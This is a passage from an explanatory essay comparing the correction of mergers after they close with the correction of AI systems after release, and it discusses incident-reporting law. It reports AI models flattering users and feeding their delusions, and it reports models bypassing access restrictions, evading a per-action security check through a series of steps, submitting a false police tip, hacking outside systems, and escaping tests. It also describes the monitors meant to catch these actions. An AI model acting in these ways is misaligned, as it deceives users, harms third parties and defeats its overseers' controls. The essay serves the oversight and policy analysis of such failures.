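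Only two of the 48 cases ended purely with a sale of assets or a similar structural change. Most combined a sale with promises about conduct. In 44% of the cases, the assets sold were no longer in the market two to four years later. Kwoka and Valletti couldn't tell whether the surviving assets had restored competition, so the true success rate could be well below 56%. The agencies probably chose cases they thought they could fix, so a typical harmful merger might be harder to undo. But some of the assets might have left the market even without the merger.

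A success rate like that greatly weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting has an expected benefit of $60 million when undoing a merger costs $50 million. If half of all attempts fail and leave the remaining harm in place, waiting has an expected loss of $7.5 million, and the agency should block the merger at the start. Kwoka and Valletti similarly want agencies to rely mainly on stricter review before mergers close, because later remedies so often fail.

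Tropeano (2020), in *Ex ante or Ex post?*, is more optimistic about later review. In his model, consumers do better on average when companies can choose between early and late review than when an agency reviews every merger beforehand. But if companies know that the agency can't undo harmful mergers, they will choose late review for those too, so the idea is hard to apply while reversals work poorly.

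In Kwoka and Valletti's data, the assets were more likely to survive when the agency had acted quickly and when the buyer was an independent company rather than a start-up or the original owner. Quick action helps because merged companies close duplicate factories, combine their product lines and move staff, so after a few years there may be no separate business left to sell. When the electronics maker Microsemi bought a rival, Semicoa, the Department of Justice sued within months, and Microsemi agreed to sell the business the following year.

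Evidence of harm takes time to collect. In hospital mergers, the full price increase took four or five years to appear. An agency that sues after a year may not be able to prove harm, but if it waits five years, the merged firms may be too integrated to separate.

The agency also needs different evidence after a merger. Beforehand, it can rely on market shares and the Clayton Act's allowance for uncertainty. The Act still applies afterwards, but a judge will want to know whether prices rose, and the company can offer other reasons for any increase, as Evanston did. In the Meta case, the FTC used monopolization law, which also required it to show that Meta was a monopoly.

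Investigating and challenging completed mergers takes staff away from reviewing new ones. A retrospective can take up to a year, according to the American submission to the OECD's *Roundtable on Impact Evaluation of Merger Decisions* (2011). If an agency plans to use the study in court, its staff also have to draft and enforce demands for data and explain the results to a judge who may know little about antitrust. The companies have little reason to hurry, because they keep profiting from the merger until the case ends.

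An agency that approved a merger with conditions may be able to revisit it without a new lawsuit. Companies can already ask to change a settlement if the market has changed. *Modifying Merger Consents* (2016) proposes giving the agencies a matching right to reopen a settlement if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. That right might have led the agencies to confront the problems with Ticketmaster sooner. It could also discourage some good mergers, since companies would be less sure that a settlement was final.

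### Learning from mergers that stay together

Reviewing a merger after completion can protect customers in later mergers even when it doesn't help those already affected. The FTC's study of the Evanston hospital merger did little for the people who paid the higher prices, but together with the agency's other hospital studies, it corrected a mistake that had led to losses in court.

The mistake came from the Elzinga-Hogarty test, which courts used to define hospital markets by measuring how many patients crossed a proposed boundary. If 30% of a suburb's patients used hospitals in the city, the test would put the suburb and the city in the same market, and a merger of the suburb's only two hospitals would look harmless. But those patients may travel for specialist care, while the other 70% want a hospital close to home and would stay even if prices rose. Prices did rise after such mergers,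 which revealed the mistake.

The FTC won 13 federal injunctions in hospital cases from 2008 to 2018, compared with two from 1997 to 2007. It calls the increase suggestive but says it can't precisely measure the effect of the retrospectives. The agency had also improved its screening tools, and it may have chosen its cases more carefully. At least one case has a direct link to the retrospectives. The appeals court cited them in the Advocate case, and the other hospital system involved was Evanston under a new name.

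This kind of learning is slow. The main hospital studies appeared in an academic journal in 2011, eleven years after Evanston bought Highland Park. The FTC also acknowledges that its economists usually write retrospectives for academic journals, so they leave out confidential information and don't explain in detail what the results mean for enforcement.

Retrospectives can also help an agency judge how strict to be. According to the American submission to the OECD, only about half of the studies of petrol mergers found statistically significant price increases, a much smaller share than in other industries. The submission suggests that the FTC's stricter enforcement against petrol mergers may be the reason. If so, the agency could expect similar results from being stricter in other industries. But petrol prices fluctuate so much that the studies' results are unusually sensitive to the method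 used, and some studies may have missed an increase.

Agencies can learn more if they plan the study before the results are known. The FTC did this for two hospital mergers, one on the border of Tennessee and Virginia and one in West Virginia, which state authorities had allowed despite its objections. It ordered the merged hospitals and five insurers to provide data over several years on prices, quality, access to care and employment. Unlike most retrospectives, these studies can test a known forecast, because the FTC's warnings were already public. However, if prices stay level, that may be because the states supervise the merged hospitals, and the FTC's forecast could still have been right.

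## Correcting AI systems after release

JELD-WEN kept its Pennsylvania plant for more than 12 years after buying it. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it in about a day, without a judge's order or a buyer. That should make a wrong forecast less harmful. But the developer first has to notice the problem, and replacing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already caused.

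### An overly flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

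| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Released the update |
| April 26–27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| May 2 | Published a detailed explanation |

OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the release began and finished reversing the update after about five. No agency has undone a merger that fast. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it could have harmed up to 5,000 people in a week.

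OpenAI's tests of the update's behavior had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and these users meant no harm. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor guide because people often like a model that agrees with them.

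OpenAI had also started rewarding the model during training for replies that earned a thumbs-up, and it believes this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In the trial, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback. Several other changes may have contributed to the problem. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, much as each in a series of small mergers can look harmless.

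A few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the trial users liked it. The failure was partly that OpenAI didn't act on weak evidence, so better tests might not have been the only way to prevent it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with behavior even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment, which in effect means accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed problems.

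The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second is unusually useful to outsiders because it describes the testers' doubts as well as the test results.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and only a limited group inside the company was using it. On July 20, OpenAI reported that the model had taken unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not caught.

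In one case, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but it bypassed restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. It spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would therefore have found nothing wrong, however realistic it was in other ways.

In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they were badly suited to catching a forbidden action spread over several steps.

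OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. By July 20, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't give the dates when it noticed the problem or paused access, so outsiders can't tell how long the correction took.

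Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. They may do worse on a kind of failure nobody has seen. An action can also turn out to be minor through luck. One missed command would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, but it timed out.

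One drawback of the monitor is that it interrupts people. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt them less often. A company that does this has to keep checking that the monitor isn't also missing more failures.

### A false tip to the police

The third case took much longer to come to light. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

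| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submitted the false tip |
| July | Anthropic began a review of past test records, which uncovered most of the cases it later reported |
| October 7 | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police |
| October 9 | Anthropic published its report, having switched off live internet access for all its internal tests |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip was submitted, though news reports put the delay at two months. The 81 days include the time it took to find the tip and the time it took to report it.

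The police had not noticed the tip themselves. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. So a spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic's correction came too late to matter. If the tip had named a real person and reached a detective, an innocent suspect could have suffered in those 81 days.

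The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that in most of them the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. OpenAI's long-running model had behaved similarly.

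### Why some problems surfaced sooner

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days partly because millions of people could see it and complain. Nobody outside Anthropic recognized that the tip was false. A customer like Steves and Sons can report a harmful merger to an agency, but people can't complain about an AI action if they don't know it happened.

When nobody complains, a company has to find problems by searching the right records. In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth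 incident, from January, that the scan had missed. Anthropic discovered the gap in the scan in August while collecting records to share with METR, an outside testing group.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Good records let Anthropic find an incident about seven months later, but it might have taken longer if an outside group had not been due to see the records. This is only one case, but it suggests that outside review can help before the reviewers have read anything.

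Limited access helped with the long-running model because fewer people were exposed to it and OpenAI was watching how they used it. But a small trial doesn't help much if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had also tried the flattering update on a small number of users, and the trial made the update look safer than it was.

Central control helped in all three cases. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o for everyone at once, and Anthropic could cut its tests off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes software the company has built that looks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When the software recognizes an attempt, blocking it immediately is better than finding it in the records months later.

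Correcting a model after release works only if the company is willing to act. OpenAI reversed its update when users were complaining loudly and an earlier version was available. Neither company had to give up a product that was making money. A slightly flattering model that kept people using ChatGPT for longer would be a harder test of that willingness, because few users might complain and the company would lose some of that extra use by fixing it.

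### Releases that can't be taken back

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run the model. They can publish a corrected version later, and hosting companies may delete the old one. But people who have already downloaded the old version can keep it, and some may prefer it because of the flaw. Marketing AI Institute points out, in discussing the GPT-4o episode, that nobody could have rolled back an open model. The developer also can't see how people use their copies, so it may never learn that something is wrong.

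How good a forecast has to be depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Waiting to see how a merger turns out can make sense if undoing it is cheap enough, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall every copy. Since it can't count on correcting a mistake, the expected benefits of the release have to outweigh the expected harms from the start. The developer could reduce the risk by running the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights only after learning from that use.

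One advantage of downloadable weights is that anyone with a copy can rerun the original model years later and check whether a better test would have found the flaw. If only the developer can run a model, outsiders need the developer's help to do this, and the developer may have retired the model.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still can't reverse everything the model does. OpenAI quickly closed a public post that its long-running model had made, but other people had already seen the method it described. Six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited the post, including one submitted by an Anthropic model. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the post had contained private data or instructions for an attack.

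### Harms that are hard to trace

Many harms would never appear in a company's records as incidents. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 ChatGPT users make a bad financial decision in a normal month, and a new model raises this to 11. Among 500 million users, that is 50,000 extra bad decisions a month. But each person would have their own reasons, and nobody could tell which 50,000 decisions were due to the model.

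A developer could measure this harm by randomly keeping some users on the old model and comparing the two groups. Merger researchers can't run such an experiment, but a developer that did wouldn't need to guess what would have happened without the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10 to 11 in 10,000, it would need about 1.6 million users in each group. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would also have to find out what happened to them outside the chat, which raises privacy problems.

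The comparison would also miss harm that spreads from one group to the other. If the new model helped people post large numbers of false stories online, users of the old model would read them too. Merger studies have a similar problem when rivals raise their prices along with the merged firm.

Even when a harm leaves a record, outsiders mostly depend on what the company tells them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed or the share of tests with a problem. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate a rate or tell whether the next model is better.

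Results from the UK's AI Security Institute are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the institute's tests of its hacking abilities in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that some of these actions affected real people and organizations. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. But another tester could repeat the experiment on a different model and compare the results.

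OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September 2026, and Anthropic followed in October. The number of published incidents does not show which company is safest, because a company that searched less thoroughly or published less would seem to have a better record.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with any fixes, without undue delay. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

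The Act will also require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor those systems in use and report serious incidents. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for most sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

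As adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules require a company to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. That could work well for a medical device that injures a patient, but it would do little about the 50,000 bad financial decisions, because nobody could link any one of them to the model.

The Commission has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Several civil society groups want it to go further, if necessary by fining companies or removing models from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about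 themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most capable AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As signed in 2025, California's law, SB 53, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police.

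SB 53, California's first AI safety law, defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

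OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also concludes that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more trivial reports, but the state would also learn about failures that happened not to hurt anyone, which may be the best warning of failures that will.

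A reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident, so it doesn't make the company look for problems. If Anthropic had found the false tip in late September and had faced a 15-day deadline, it could have reported the tip after 81 days and still been on time. Requiring companies to search their records regularly would shorten the delay more.

### Who reviews the decision to release?

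The public reviews described so far cover specific incidents. The AI Security Institute reported on a failure in its own testing, and the Commission is asking about particular events. A systematic retrospective would compare what developers expected with what happened across a set of releases, including uneventful ones. Neither the European law nor California's, as first adopted, required a public body to do this. OpenAI's check of its deployment simulation forecasts comes close, but the company was evaluating its own predictions.

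Studying only the failures can make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, and its testers have doubts about 20 of them. Five updates turn out badly, including four that the testers had doubted. A reviewer who studies only the five failures will find that the testers warned about 80% of them, and may conclude that the company should always listen to its testers. But only 4 of their 20 warnings were right. To decide whether delaying all 20 updates is worthwhile, the company would need to know about the other 16.

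OpenAI has described the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update that failed. To judge how much weight such doubts deserve, a reviewer would also need to know how often updates that felt slightly off to testers turned out fine. Companies have little reason to publish a long explanation of a release that went well, so a public body would probably have to ask for those records.
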